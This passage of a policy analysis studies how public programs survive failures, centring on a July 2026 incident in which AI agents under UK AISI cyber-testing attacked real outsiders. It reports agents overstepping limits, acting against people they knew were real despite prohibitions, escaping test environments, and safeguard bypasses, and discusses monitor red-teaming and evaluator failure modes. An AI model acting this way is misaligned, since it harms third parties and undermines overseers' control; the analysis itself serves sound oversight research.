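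In the Apollo, polio vaccine and swine flu cases, the responsible agency quickly investigated itself, so the quality of the inquiry does not distinguish the two programs that survived from the one that ended. An independent inquiry may still produce better findings, but Apollo and the polio vaccine recovered without one.

Apollo and the polio vaccine program also survived even though information had been withheld. Withholding information therefore doesn't always do the damage it did in the Gelsinger case, where missing safety reports spread the blame from one team to a whole field. The Senate committee decided that the review withheld in Apollo's case had nothing to do with the deaths. Nobody had required polio vaccine companies to report discarded batches, so much of the fault lay with the rules, which the government could rewrite in a month.

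The role of organized opposition in these cases only partly fits Birkland's theory. Opponents closed the collider and the corporation without a sudden event to help them, so a persistent coalition and rising costs can be enough to end a program. In the two cases where a program survived a visible failure, no strong group was ready to push for cancellation.

The clearest difference between the programs that survived and the one that ended is whether officials could fix the cause of the failure and whether people still wanted the result. Polio came back every summer, and stricter testing addressed the specific fault. In the swine flu campaign, doctors could not say which part of the vaccine was harming nerves, and the disease had vanished. It is impossible to tell from these cases which factor mattered more, because both surviving programs had both advantages and the swine flu campaign had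 neither.

### How little five cases can prove

Only three of the five programs had a visible failure, and two of those survived. Suppose that all five factors in the table had nothing to do with survival, and that each was present or absent by the toss of a fair coin. The chance that a given factor would be present in both survivors and absent from the program that ended is ½ × ½ × ½, or 1 in 8. The chance that at least one of five such factors would match this pattern is

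1 − (7/8)⁵ ≈ 0.49.

Searching through five irrelevant factors would therefore turn up an apparent explanation about half the time. Two factors matched here, which would happen by chance about 12 percent of the time if the factors were independent. The real chance is higher, because patients and politicians are more likely to want a vaccine or a spacecraft once engineers have repaired it.

Programs may instead survive because they are nearly done, which would explain these cases equally well. By 1967, NASA had already paid for much of Apollo's hardware, and the polio vaccine was finished and tested, while the collider still needed most of its money.

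The ratings are also judgments by people who know how each program ended. Through most of the 1960s, between 45 and 60 percent of Americans told pollsters that the government was spending too much on space. Someone rating Apollo in February 1967 could reasonably have marked public demand as weak, and demand would then no longer distinguish the programs that survived from the one that ended.

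## The July 2026 incident at the UK AI Security Institute

The story of the July 2026 incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has not ended, unlike those of Apollo and the polio program. What AISI kept and lost in the four months after it is early evidence of how a public evaluator of AI fares after a visible failure.

### What happened

AISI measures how much an AI model could help a hacker by setting it a challenge on a simulated computer network. The model works as an agent, using tools and taking many steps without human help. In late July, AISI tested seven models in 122 runs to compare an established network with a new one. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of those runs went beyond the exercise and took 19 actions against real people and organizations online.

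| Model | Runs | Runs that went out of bounds | Actions out of bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

These counts give an unreliable estimate, about one time in five, of how often Mythos 5 misbehaves. Most of the 19 actions belonged to one sustained effort by a single agent, and AISI said it could not tell how likely the behavior would be in other conditions.

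On the morning of July 28, AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test machine. Staff began reviewing the run within minutes, stopped all related tests and contained the activity within about an hour of the alert. The agents had started on July 25, however, and some of their activity had gone unnoticed for up to three days.

AISI published its account on August 4, a week after the alert, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI's investigators found no real-world harm. They gave much of the credit to cautious people outside the institute and wrote that in several cases the margin between failure and success had been narrow.

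### The faults AISI admitted

AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' safety filters to learn what a capable attacker could do with the models. Open internet access was standard in its hacking tests at the time. AISI had accepted the risk with earlier, weaker models, and it admitted that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as models improved.

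AISI also had no system for monitoring tests as they ran. In some runs, mistakes in the instructions made the task appear impossible to finish within the rules. That explains only part of the behavior, since other agents broke the rules even though they had everything they needed. AISI had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone either, because it assumed their training made this unnecessary.

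AISI also had a recent warning. On July 21 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The first of the actions at AISI came four days later, which was too little time to rebuild a testing system but enough to suspend a test that gives hacking agents access to the open internet.

Most of these faults lay in AISI's normal way of running hacking tests, so other tests of that kind probably shared them. The faults were apparently confined to part of AISI's work, since AISI said that all its other evaluations already had finer controls on internet access. AISI also began auditing past evaluations for similar behavior that nobody had noticed, which should help show how far the faults extended.

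### Blame in the press and from experts

Several headlines blamed the models, including Moon's *OpenAI and Anthropic models went on a hacking spree* (2026), in Engadget, and MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026). In the civil service's trade press, Dunton's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* (2026) presented AISI as having raised the alarm. This coverage fits the experiments in which people readily generalized from one AI's misconduct to AIs in general.

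Experts were harder on the institute. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* quoted Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, on several recent incidents at AISI and at AI companies. OpenAI's agents had found a way out of containment, and tests by Anthropic and Meta had been connected to the internet by accident, while AISI had connected its agents on purpose. Martin thought the common failure was a lack of monitoring, and said, "You just don't test without monitoring." Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, objected to talk of AI "going rogue" because it could hide the human decisions that made the incident possible.

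Marius Hobbhahn runs the testing company Apollo Research, whose business depends on tests like these. He defended the experiment as "good science and reasonable practice" and thought AISI was right to disclose what happened, but he agreed with Martin that purpose-built monitoring should have been running from the start. AISI declined Scientific American's interview requests, so its written reports were its only response to these criticisms.

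### What ministers and Parliament did

The government's main response was a written statement to Parliament on September 7, *Artificial intelligence update* (HCWS314). In it, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026), described the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI together and wrote that thorough monitoring and existing security measures of the kind the NCSC advises "would have almost certainly prevented these incidents."

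That is a severe judgment on AISI, because one public body had run a dangerous test without precautions that another public body recommends. (The NCSC published its practical advice on deploying agents only in August, but the need to monitor a dangerous test was not new.) Narayan, however, spread the criticism over three organizations. The passage that dealt only with AISI listed what it had done since, including stopping the tests and publishing its findings. Narayan also pointed to £115 million for two new programs, one on AI and biological threats and the other to help the government respond to incidents involving agents.

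Members of Parliament asked few questions about AISI's part in the affair. In a letter of September 4, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, asked Narayan four questions about OpenAI's Hugging Face incident, none of which concerned the incident at AISI.

In the sharpest letter to AISI, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, Liam Byrne (2026) complained that AISI had taken almost two months to answer a request to meet the committee he chairs, and had then offered a date when members were away. "This is not the way we expect public institutions to work together with Parliament," he wrote. Byrne did not mention the incident, which overlapped with the delay and may have kept AISI's managers busy. When his committee asked about regulation later that month, Narayan (2026) replied that the government was examining how its institutions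 and rules needed to respond to AI.

AISI and former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns gave evidence to Byrne's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on October 13. The committee then opened a long-term inquiry, and its *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) lists the reasons as whistleblower testimony, resignations by safety experts and extreme warnings from security officials. Byrne directed his complaints at the AI companies and at a government that had not decided how or when to act. The committee planned to compare the companies' own processes for testing and reporting incidents with the protections proposed in a new cybersecurity bill.

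### Repairs and reviews

AISI paused its highest-risk hacking tests and promised that, before resuming them, it would tighten control of internet access, set up live monitoring, and reconsider how it designed the tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on October 1, reported that AISI had made all three changes with the NCSC's help and could resume most of its evaluation work. The pause had lasted about nine weeks, far less than the lull in US energy lending after Solyndra.

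Staff now have to justify internet access for each test instead of granting it by default. They should also design tests assuming that a capable model may try to exceed its instructions. These changes are sensible, but they could make tests less realistic. If an agent in a test has fewer tools than a real attacker, AISI may underestimate what the model can do. AISI has said it wants to keep its tests realistic, and only later results can show whether it has.

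On October 23 AISI published *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, a study of why the model had acted as it did. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the most serious run from just before the agent acted. This time they simulated the internet, so that nothing the model did could reach anyone. They also edited the agent's summary of its earlier work to include up to 16 pieces of evidence that its target was a real person with no part in the test.

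With all 16 additions, Mythos 5 still went ahead in every sample, although it usually answered, when the researchers asked it directly, that doing so would harm a real person. When they added an explicit instruction not to attack, it went ahead in 3 of 25 samples. A clear prohibition might therefore have prevented much of what happened in July, but AISI could not have relied on it. The instruction was in the agent's summary, whereas testers would normally put it in the original task, where it might work better. Five of the six other models in this part of the study showed a similar but smaller gap between their answers and their actions.

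Järviniemi and colleagues said they examined only how the model's own failings contributed to the incident. They worked closely with Anthropic, which published a parallel analysis the same day. AISI had an interest in showing that the model was at fault, and Anthropic in showing that the conditions were unusual. Readers can compare the two accounts, but both come from organizations involved in the incident.

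In August AISI announced that it intended to have METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models and investigates incidents, carry out an outside review, though the two were still discussing its scope. As of the October study, nearly three months after the incident, AISI was still sharing transcripts with METR and the review had not appeared. METR has published an investigation of OpenAI's Hugging Face incident with Redwood Research, another AI safety group. Until METR publishes its review of AISI, the public has mainly AISI's own account of how it made its decisions.

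### Did the program lose support?

If the incident discredited AISI, the damage should show up in at least one of the four things a program can lose: public support, political support, funding and officials' willingness to take risks.

Public opinion is the least useful test because few people are likely to have had an opinion of AISI beforehand. A petition to give the institute legal authority, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Establish the AI Security Institute as a statutory body* (2025), had only 15 signatures in its early days and was on course for fewer than 100.

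Politicians gave the institute more to do. On October 12, AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) described the institute's part in developing international principles and standards for AI security, which the prime minister had committed to in September. It added that AISI was not seeking to impose requirements on developers. The same day, the Cabinet Office announced that AISI and the NCSC were working on how to respond to incidents involving agents, and that the government would look at ways to identify and report near misses, two subjects on which AISI now had direct experience.

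The prime minister, Andy Burnham, openly relied on the institute. On November 30 his office published AISI's briefing on the risks of AI, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). Burnham also offered AISI's expertise to other countries, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). If he had thought the July incident had discredited AISI, he would have had good reason to keep some distance from it.

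That announcement also described an additional £500 million from the November Budget, on top of £200 million from the previous spending review. The new money covers tests of advanced AI, cyber defenses that use AI, and protection for schools, hospitals and councils. The Prime Minister's Office did not say how much each would get, so the full £500 million can't be treated as an increase for AISI. Still, the government was willing to put more money into AI testing four months after its own testers had a serious incident.

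*The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026), published in The House magazine, asked whether the institute was still fit for purpose, and its headline linked the question to growing calls for regulation. Such calls predated the incident. Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* records that in October 2025 a member of the House of Lords asked whether the government would give AISI binding regulatory functions, and a minister answered that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems. In May 2026 an MP told ministers that voluntary commitments made through AISI were not enough, according to Westminster Brief. These critics wanted a public tester with more power over companies. People could agree with them without losing confidence in AISI's competence, although a more powerful AISI would also need to be more careful.

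The incident's effect on staffing is harder to assess. Cavanaugh and Camilleri wrote in November that AISI had been "highly effective" and had brought top technical talent into government despite paying less than companies do. Their judgment covers three years of recruiting, so it cannot show whether anyone resigned or decided not to apply because of the incident.

AISI became more cautious, as it said it should, but it kept taking on difficult work and still had access to models. On December 2, Kovacs (2026), in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*, reported that two OpenAI models had beaten the most difficult hacking test AISI had yet built.

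### The loss of access in September

AISI lost important access to new AI models that autumn. Jones (2026) reported in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that Anthropic released the model in early September without submitting it to AISI first, which had never happened before. Later that month, companies stopped giving AISI early access to new models altogether. On September 25, Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that AISI would not get to test new models from either company. Access returned after 17 days.

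Cavanaugh and Camilleri attribute this to a White House request that developers hold back new models from AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews, though coming so soon after the July report, it could look like a punishment. The request makes little sense as a response to poor security in Britain, because an American review would not make AISI's test environment safer. Jones's account of the earlier Mythos 5.1 release does not connect it with the July incident either. The model was at first available only to American organizations, after a summer in which the US government had restricted exports of an earlier version.

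The companies' behavior also counts against the punishment theory. A month after AISI published its account of what OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had done, OpenAI let AISI test its Astra model, and Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 the same week. By October 23 AISI had also run experiments on Mythos 5.1, with access to the model's full written reasoning and with the hacking safeguards turned off. Companies that doubted AISI's ability to handle their models safely probably would not have allowed that.

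An American official may still have privately cited the incident as a reason for putting American reviews first. The public evidence cannot rule this out, and AISI announced its repairs ten days before its access returned. But AISI's dependence on voluntary access is enough to explain the interruption, and it would have left the institute just as exposed if the July tests had gone perfectly.

### Why the damage was small

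The absence of victims is the most obvious explanation, and it probably helped AISI, but it wasn't enough by itself to protect the institute. The incident had no victim comparable to Jesse Gelsinger and no financial loss like Solyndra's for newspapers to report. But the accident at Three Mile Island apparently killed nobody either, and it still hurt the nuclear industry.

Early disclosure may have helped too. AISI told the public within a week and admitted several faults, whereas after Gelsinger's death journalists and regulators had to uncover many of the facts. AISI deserves credit for this, but perhaps less than it might seem, because it probably could not have kept the matter quiet for long. People outside the institute had already noticed suspicious activity, and AISI had to contact those affected. The experiment on AI and expert advisors is another reason not to assume that finding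 its own mistake earned AISI much.

The incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta probably did more to protect AISI, because they made its failure one example of a wider problem. Anthropic reported four incidents in which a mistake had connected models to the internet after they had been told they had no access. Beside them, AISI looked like one of several careful organizations surprised by fast-moving technology. The comparison was a little generous to AISI, which had opened the connection on purpose and could have learned from OpenAI's recent experience. But it was also partly fair, because when several organizations with different staff and methods run into the same trouble, the cause probably lies partly in the models they share and in habits common to the field.

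AISI also used the incident to argue for its own work, calling the agents' conduct "precisely the kind of behaviour AISI exists to uncover." This is partly true. AISI published a detailed account of behavior that the models' developers needed to know about, then studied it. But the test was meant to measure hacking ability, and AISI discovered the behavior because its general security system happened to detect strange traffic.

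Birkland's work on focusing events suggests another reason. Unlike the US loan program, AISI had no organized opponents waiting for it to fail. Its critics in Parliament mostly wanted stronger public testing, and no sizable group was campaigning to close it.

None of these explanations shows what would have happened without the incident. By November Parliament had heard from whistleblowers, and the government was dealing with an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions that Burnham suspected AI tools had made possible. Britain was also preparing to lead the G20, the group of large economies, with AI at the top of its agenda. Ministers therefore had plenty of reasons to support AI testing. The incident may have slightly increased that support or kept it from growing more, and an outside observer could not tell which.

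Four months is also a short time. The missing safety reports that implicated the rest of gene therapy came to light only in the months after Gelsinger's death. AISI could still face something similar if METR's review or the audit of past tests finds earlier episodes that the institute missed. The July incident would then look much less like a lapse that AISI caught in an hour.

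## What a discrediting failure of public AI evaluation would look like

AISI's July incident, in which AI agents under test attacked outsiders, shows one way a public evaluator can fail. An evaluator can also find nothing wrong with a model that later does serious harm, raise a false alarm, lose its independence, or pay for years of safety research that nobody can use. The table compares these failures as scenarios. Milder versions of some have already happened, though none has closed a program.

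| Failure | Who would see it | Who would get the blame | Would other work share the cause? | Closest earlier case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False assurance | Everyone, because the harm would be news | The developer, then the evaluator | Yes, if the tests had a blind spot | Cutter's polio vaccine |
| Harm or a leak caused by the evaluator | The victims or the developers | The evaluator | Often, because tests share systems and rules | Gelsinger's death |
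| Costly false alarm | The developer and its customers | Officials who acted on it, then the evaluator | Only if the test or the threshold was wrong | Swine flu vaccination, 1976 |
| Loss of independence | Insiders, then reporters and legislators | The government | Almost always | Japan's nuclear regulator before 2011 |
| Safety research with nothing to show | Auditors and political opponents | Officials who chose the projects | Only if the whole selection was poor | Gene therapy in the mid-1990s |

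### False assurance

A false assurance is a finding or impression that a system is safe enough, followed by serious harm from that system. Suppose AISI tests a model before its release and finds no serious weakness in its safeguards. Six months later, criminals get around the safeguards and use the model to shut down a hospital network. Most early questions would go to the developer, but reporters would soon learn that AISI had tested the model, and patients' families would ask what the test had been for.

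Some misses are likely even if the testers are good. Narayan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament, reported that AISI had tested more than 30 models in its first two years, or about 15 a year. Nobody knows how often its tests miss something. Assume a 2 percent chance, for each model, that it has a serious fault and the tests fail to find it. If the misses are independent, the formula used earlier for loan defaults gives the chance of at least one:

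1 − 0.98¹⁵ ≈ 0.26 in one year, and

1 − 0.98⁷⁵ ≈ 0.78 in five years.

The 2 percent is only an assumption, so it helps to try other values.

| Chance of a missed fault in each model | At least one miss in a year | At least one miss in five years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 7% | 31% |
| 2% | 26% | 78% |
| 5% | 54% | 98% |

Most missed faults would probably never cause a scandal, because somebody would have to exploit the fault and do visible harm, and investigators would have to trace the harm to the model. If one miss in ten caused a scandal, the 2 percent assumption would imply about a 3 percent chance of a public false assurance in a year and 14 percent in five years. The share of misses that cause scandals could rise, since Narayan also reported a clear upward trend in AI capabilities.

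The calculation assumes that misses are independent, but several could come from one blind spot, such as an attack method no tester has thought of. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance in any year that the tests have a blind spot, and that the blind spot makes them miss a serious fault in 20 percent of models. The average is still 2 percent per model, but the chance of at least one miss in the year falls from 26 percent to about 10 percent. However, a year with misses would have about three among the 15 models, and the public would be right to doubt all of that year's results.

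The Cutter incident is the closest precedent, because the government licensed the faulty vaccine after seeing only part of the companies' records. AISI likewise sees only the models that developers choose to share. An AI evaluator might tighten its tests as quickly as the polio program did, but the faulty model could be harder to withdraw than the vaccine was. Policymakers may have no way to fix a problem after a developer has released an open model, which anyone can copy, according to an article in the legal and security journal Lawfare.

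### Harm or a leak caused by the evaluator

The July incident had no known victim. In a worse version, agents under test would break into a clinic and delete its patient records. Gelsinger's death is the nearest comparison, because in both cases the people running a test harm someone they had a duty to protect. Gelsinger had agreed to take part without knowing all the risks, but the clinic would not have agreed at all. The evaluator could blame the developer's model, even though the evaluator would have chosen the test conditions.

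A program could lose most of its work through a leak with hardly any change in the polls. Evaluators work with unreleased models, sometimes with the safeguards off, and they keep records of what defeated those safeguards. If a thief copied the records, most of the public would probably not understand the loss, but developers would, and they could stop sharing models the next day because neither AISI nor CAISI can compel them to continue. Even developers whose secrets weren't stolen would have good reason to worry, since the same systems might hold theirs too.

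Faults can also spread between evaluators. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, wrote to the commerce secretary in August that the Chinese model Kimi K3 had escaped from a test environment run by outside testers and reached the open internet. If several public bodies used the same testing software, one flaw in it could cause failures at all of them, and the public might reasonably conclude that nobody knew how to run such tests safely.

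### A costly false alarm

The closest real example of a damaging false alarm is a dispute in June 2026, although no public evaluator raised the alarm and people still disagree about whether it was false. On June 9, Anthropic released its Fable 5 model to the public and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, to selected partners. Three days later, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), filed in the nonprofit's lawsuit for records of the government's AI rules. The company could not check its users' nationality, so it cut everyone off.

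The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Their prompts led the model to identify several software flaws and to write code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. Anthropic replied that several weaker models could find the same flaws and that every model it tried could write the same demonstration. The administration said it feared that hostile actors could bypass the guardrails, according to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, published by the law and policy site Just Security, notes that the administration did not publish the order.

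Officials restored access to Mythos 5 for more than 100 American companies and agencies in late June and lifted the controls on June 30. Commerce Secretary Lutnick said Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity. *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance*, a commentary from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favors free markets, calls this strong-arming. Anthropic also added a filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time but stops more harmless requests.

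Whether the alarm was false depends on what officials were worried about. If they thought Fable 5 gave attackers something new, Anthropic's comparison with weaker models suggests they were wrong, though the company ran the comparison itself and had a lot to lose. If they were worried that someone had already bypassed what Anthropic called its strongest safeguards ever, they were right, and the new filter suggests the safeguards needed fixing.

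Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organized an open letter from cybersecurity leaders asking the administration to lift its export ban on Fable and Mythos. According to Hendrix in *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos Export Ban*, the dispute also made foreign governments question whether to rely on American AI. Critics blamed the administration much more than CAISSI. Anthropic says CAISSI's researchers had tested the safeguards before and after the change and agreed that they were extremely strong.

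An evaluator that raised the alarm itself would be more exposed to blame. Suppose CAISI reports that a new model can help design a pathogen, and officials persuade the developer to delay its release for three months. Outside biologists then show that the test had marked wrong answers as right. The developer would know exactly what the delay had cost, officials would have good reason to blame the testers, and other results from the same test would be suspect. The closest precedent is swine flu, because officials acted against a threat that never arrived. But the swine flu virus was real, whereas the evidence of danger in this scenario would have come from grading errors.

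Even a sound policy will produce some false alarms. Suppose that delaying a model costs $100 million and releasing a dangerous one costs $2 billion. Delay is worthwhile whenever the chance of danger is above 100/2,000, or 5 percent. An evaluator that recommends delay at 6 percent is giving good advice, but about 94 out of 100 such models will turn out to be safe. Critics could cite those delays as proof of incompetence.

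### Loss of independence

An evaluator's findings are worth little if people believe that someone else decides what it may find or publish. CAISSI already faces this suspicion. On November 8, the Associated Press reported that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The story, which ABC News carried as *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), relied on two former officials who asked for anonymity to protect current staff.

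CAISI was in a weak position to resist. In April the administration removed its director, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months, and the head of NIST has filled in since. The center receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget.

CAISSI had also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed. In the August letter, Khanna asked why, citing news reports that someone had blocked their release, and complained that the center's latest evaluations of Chinese models left out propaganda and censorship, which the administration's own AI plan had told it to study. CAISSI had still been publishing in July, when it and AISI released a joint preliminary assessment of Kimi K3's hacking abilities. Earlier, in May, the Commerce Department had taken down details of its testing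 agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI within a week of announcing them, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026).

Critics of the White House arrangement fear that officials could change or bury findings to please the AI industry. Others argue that being closer to the president could bring CAISI more influence and perhaps more money. The AP described no case of anyone altering a finding, and the White House did not answer its specific questions about CAISI. The center was never fully independent, because it belongs to the Commerce Department, whose secretary answers to the president. Published reports were the main way for outsiders to check whether politics had affected its work, so ending them seems more serious than adding an informal line to the White House.

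Protect Democracy's lawsuit is also about secrecy, but CAISSI is not a defendant. On September 1 the group sued the Treasury, two White House offices and the Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls, using the law that gives the public access to government records. The president's June order had told agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government up to 30 days of exclusive access to a powerful model, and "trusted partners" could then use the model before the public did. On August 3 an unnamed White House official said the framework was finished but would not describe it, although it was not classified.

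Protect Democracy wants the text of the framework, the names of the participants, the legal basis and the criteria for choosing trusted partners. It argues that without these, nobody can tell whether officials are favoring particular companies. These are a plaintiff's arguments, and governments have a reason to keep some details of testing secret, since a developer who knew the thresholds could tune a model to stay just below them. But the group has not asked for the classified thresholds, and a list of participants seems unlikely to help anyone cheat.

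Japan's nuclear regulator before Fukushima is the closest precedent, because the public learned the details of its ties to the industry only after the accident. If investigators found after an AI disaster that officials had suppressed one CAISSI report, people would have good reason to doubt all the others, including those that officials had not interfered with.

### The ARIA dispute

Britain's dispute involved the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk research and started with £800 million of public money, according to Computer Weekly's *Advanced Research and Invention Agency gets CEO and chairman*. Its first chair, Matt Clifford, had advised the prime minister on AI and helped build the taskforce that became AISI. On September 2, 2026, Clifford announced a new job managing Anthropic's relations with governments outside North America, and he planned to keep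 the ARIA post.

Two days later Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science committee, wrote to the AI minister that this was a "clear conflict of interest." She asked what assessment the government had made, and what would stop commercially valuable information from passing to Anthropic. Clifford decided on September 6 to resign, saying the new job should not distract from ARIA's work.

ARIA replied that the business department had reviewed the arrangement and agreed safeguards. Anthropic said that Clifford had played no part in its commercial discussions with ARIA and could not see them, according to The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job*. Those discussions mattered because ARIA pays to use Anthropic's technology.

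The science minister, Chris McDonald (2026), replied for the government on September 18. Officials had learned of the job on July 31 and agreed on safeguards in August. Clifford had to stay out of decisions that could benefit Anthropic and could not use ARIA's information to help the company. Clifford would remain chair until November 6 while the government began looking for a successor. Until then, ARIA could not agree to any partnerships with Anthropic and had to report to the department every two weeks on how it was applying the safeguards.

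A second committee, the Business and Trade Committee led by Liam Byrne, asked ministers to publish their assessments and complained that the department had not told it directly about the resignation (*Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA*, 2026). Nobody has accused Clifford of acting improperly. The immediate problem was that one person held two jobs, which a resignation could fix. But the officials who thought the safeguards were enough could still make the same judgment about someone else. At CAISI, the concern is who controls the center's work, and replacing one person would not settle that.

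### Safety research with nothing to show

Governments also pay for research on making AI safer, and a research program can fail for years without anyone noticing. For example, a government could spend £100 million over five years on new safety methods before an auditor finds that no developer uses any of them. Opponents would look for the strangest grant and put its title in a headline. They would blame the officials who chose the projects, because few voters could name the researchers.

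ARIA has faced mild questioning about its results, though its research ranges from neurotechnology to climate science and much of it is not about AI safety. In July 2025, about three years after the agency appointed its first chair, a minister defended it in the House of Lords (Parallel Parliament, 2025). The minister credited it with eight new start-ups and with attracting seven overseas companies to open British subsidiaries, and said its projects were "all at an early stage." That was a fair answer for high-risk research, but a minister could have said the same of a program that was making no progress.

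Bad luck may also leave a good research program with nothing to show. If 20 projects each have an independent 10 percent chance of success, the chance that all of them fail is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 percent. If the government puts the same money into five projects with the same odds, the chance rises to 59 percent. Concentrating money on a few risky projects therefore makes the scenario above more likely.

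Gene therapy in the mid-1990s, with its many trials and no proven benefit, is a closer match than Solyndra, the comparison critics would probably make. A single dead-end AI project would be little evidence about the others. If a whole portfolio produced nothing, officials might have made the same mistake across projects, such as paying for methods that worked only on older kinds of model. In that case the program would resemble the Synthetic Fuels Corporation, whose projects made less sense as the price of oil fell.

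American critics of CAISI currently think the center has too little money, and OpenAI has urged policymakers to give it more. The extra funding in Britain's November Budget is a more obvious target for anyone looking for waste.

### Why evaluators get little credit

The public rarely sees an AI evaluator's successes. If testers find a serious weakness in a model and the developer fixes it before release, people see an ordinary product launch. The polio program could compare illness among vaccinated and unvaccinated children, and the energy loan office could point to Tesla's repayment. A public evaluator cannot show that an attack would have happened without its work. It often cannot describe the weakness either, because the details could help attackers or reveal a company's secrets. Most people will therefore hear about its failures but not its successes, as if they had heard about a loan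 default but none of the repayments.

The word "tested" makes the problem worse if people take it to mean "safe." AISI has declined since its founding to certify any system as safe, but developers have an interest in mentioning its tests. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) listed AISI and the US government among the testers who had spent thousands of hours trying to defeat the model's safeguards. It said the tests showed that the safeguards were substantially more effective than those of any earlier model.

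Anthropic also warned that perfect protection was probably impossible, so a careful reader would not have concluded that Fable 5 was safe. But a customer who remembered only that two governments had tested it might have thought it was. If criminals had then used Fable 5 in a major attack, journalists could have quoted the company's statement against both governments, even though neither had approved the model's release. AISI's own descriptions of its work give it only limited protection, because other people will describe that work too.

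### Would a disaster help evaluators?

Many people expect an AI disaster to increase support for public testing, and there is evidence for this. After Anthropic's Mythos model showed unusual hacking ability, Kevin Hassett, the director of the White House National Economic Council, called for a system like the FDA's that would require developers to prove a model was safe before release. After AI agents escaped from test environments, members of Congress proposed a "kill switch" and a law that would give developers seven days to report dangerous capabilities or safety incidents to the Commerce Department, according to *AI Models Are Escaping Their Cages*, from Rep. Lieu's office. In Britain, ministers gave AISI more to do after its July incident.

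Such support can also disappear quickly. Hassett proposed FDA-style approval, and by that evening the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, had backed away from it, according to AEI's *A New AI Model Just Changed the Cybersecurity Game. Washington Wasn’t Ready*. The Lawfare article argues that proposals like Hassett's are overreach, so a scare could also strengthen the case against licensing.

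The effect of an AI disaster on a public evaluator would probably depend on what the evaluator had done beforehand. If the developer had refused to share the model that caused the disaster, the obvious lesson would be to give the evaluator legal powers. If the developer had ignored the evaluator's warning, the evaluator would also gain support, but only if it could prove it had given the warning, which might be difficult if it publishes nothing. If the evaluator had tested the model and missed the fault, its supporters would ask for better tests and its opponents would question whether the government should pay for tests at all.

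Even a large increase in demand for testing might not save the body that failed. Japan tightened its nuclear safety rules after Fukushima but gave the job of enforcing them to a new regulator. Britain could likewise respond to a false assurance by making AI testing compulsory and assigning it to a body other than AISI. The United States has renamed its evaluator twice and repeatedly changed its director, so closing CAISI and moving the work to an intelligence agency would be a smaller step. Government testing of AI might then expand while the public learned less about the results.

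## Building a public program that can survive a failure

After a failure, people argue about how many failures are normal, who should investigate, which work should stop and when officials should have spoken up. Officials can settle much of this beforehand, when nobody knows whom the answers will favor. No design will save every program. Congress canceled the Super Collider even though there had been no accident, and an evaluator whose tests don't work should lose support. A good design protects a program after an isolated failure but still reveals when several failures share a cause.

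### Announcing losses in advance

The US loan program's reserve for defaults gave auditors a forecast to check, but did little for the program's reputation because few voters had heard of the reserve.

Even a good vaccine injures a few people, and by the mid-1980s lawsuits were driving American manufacturers out of the market. In 1986 Congress created a program that compensates injured people without making them prove fault, and later funded it with a small tax on each dose. Lawsuits against manufacturers then fell sharply.

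A public evaluator of AI could set aside money for anyone its tests harm. It could also announce how often it expects to miss a serious fault in a model, but nobody currently knows that figure. Outsiders could help estimate it by hiding known faults in a model and counting how many the testers find. METR, the organization that AISI chose for its outside review, has done similar work on companies' defenses. According to METR's *Updates*, a METR employee spent three weeks in 2026 attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents. Later that year, a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee did the same at OpenAI. Both exercises revealed new weaknesses.

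Even if testers found every planted fault, some doubt would remain. Testers who miss 10 percent of faults would still find all 30 in a set of 30 about 4 percent of the time (0.9³⁰). Outsiders can plant only the kinds of fault that somebody already knows about, so the exercise cannot show whether testers would catch the kinds that the whole field overlooks.

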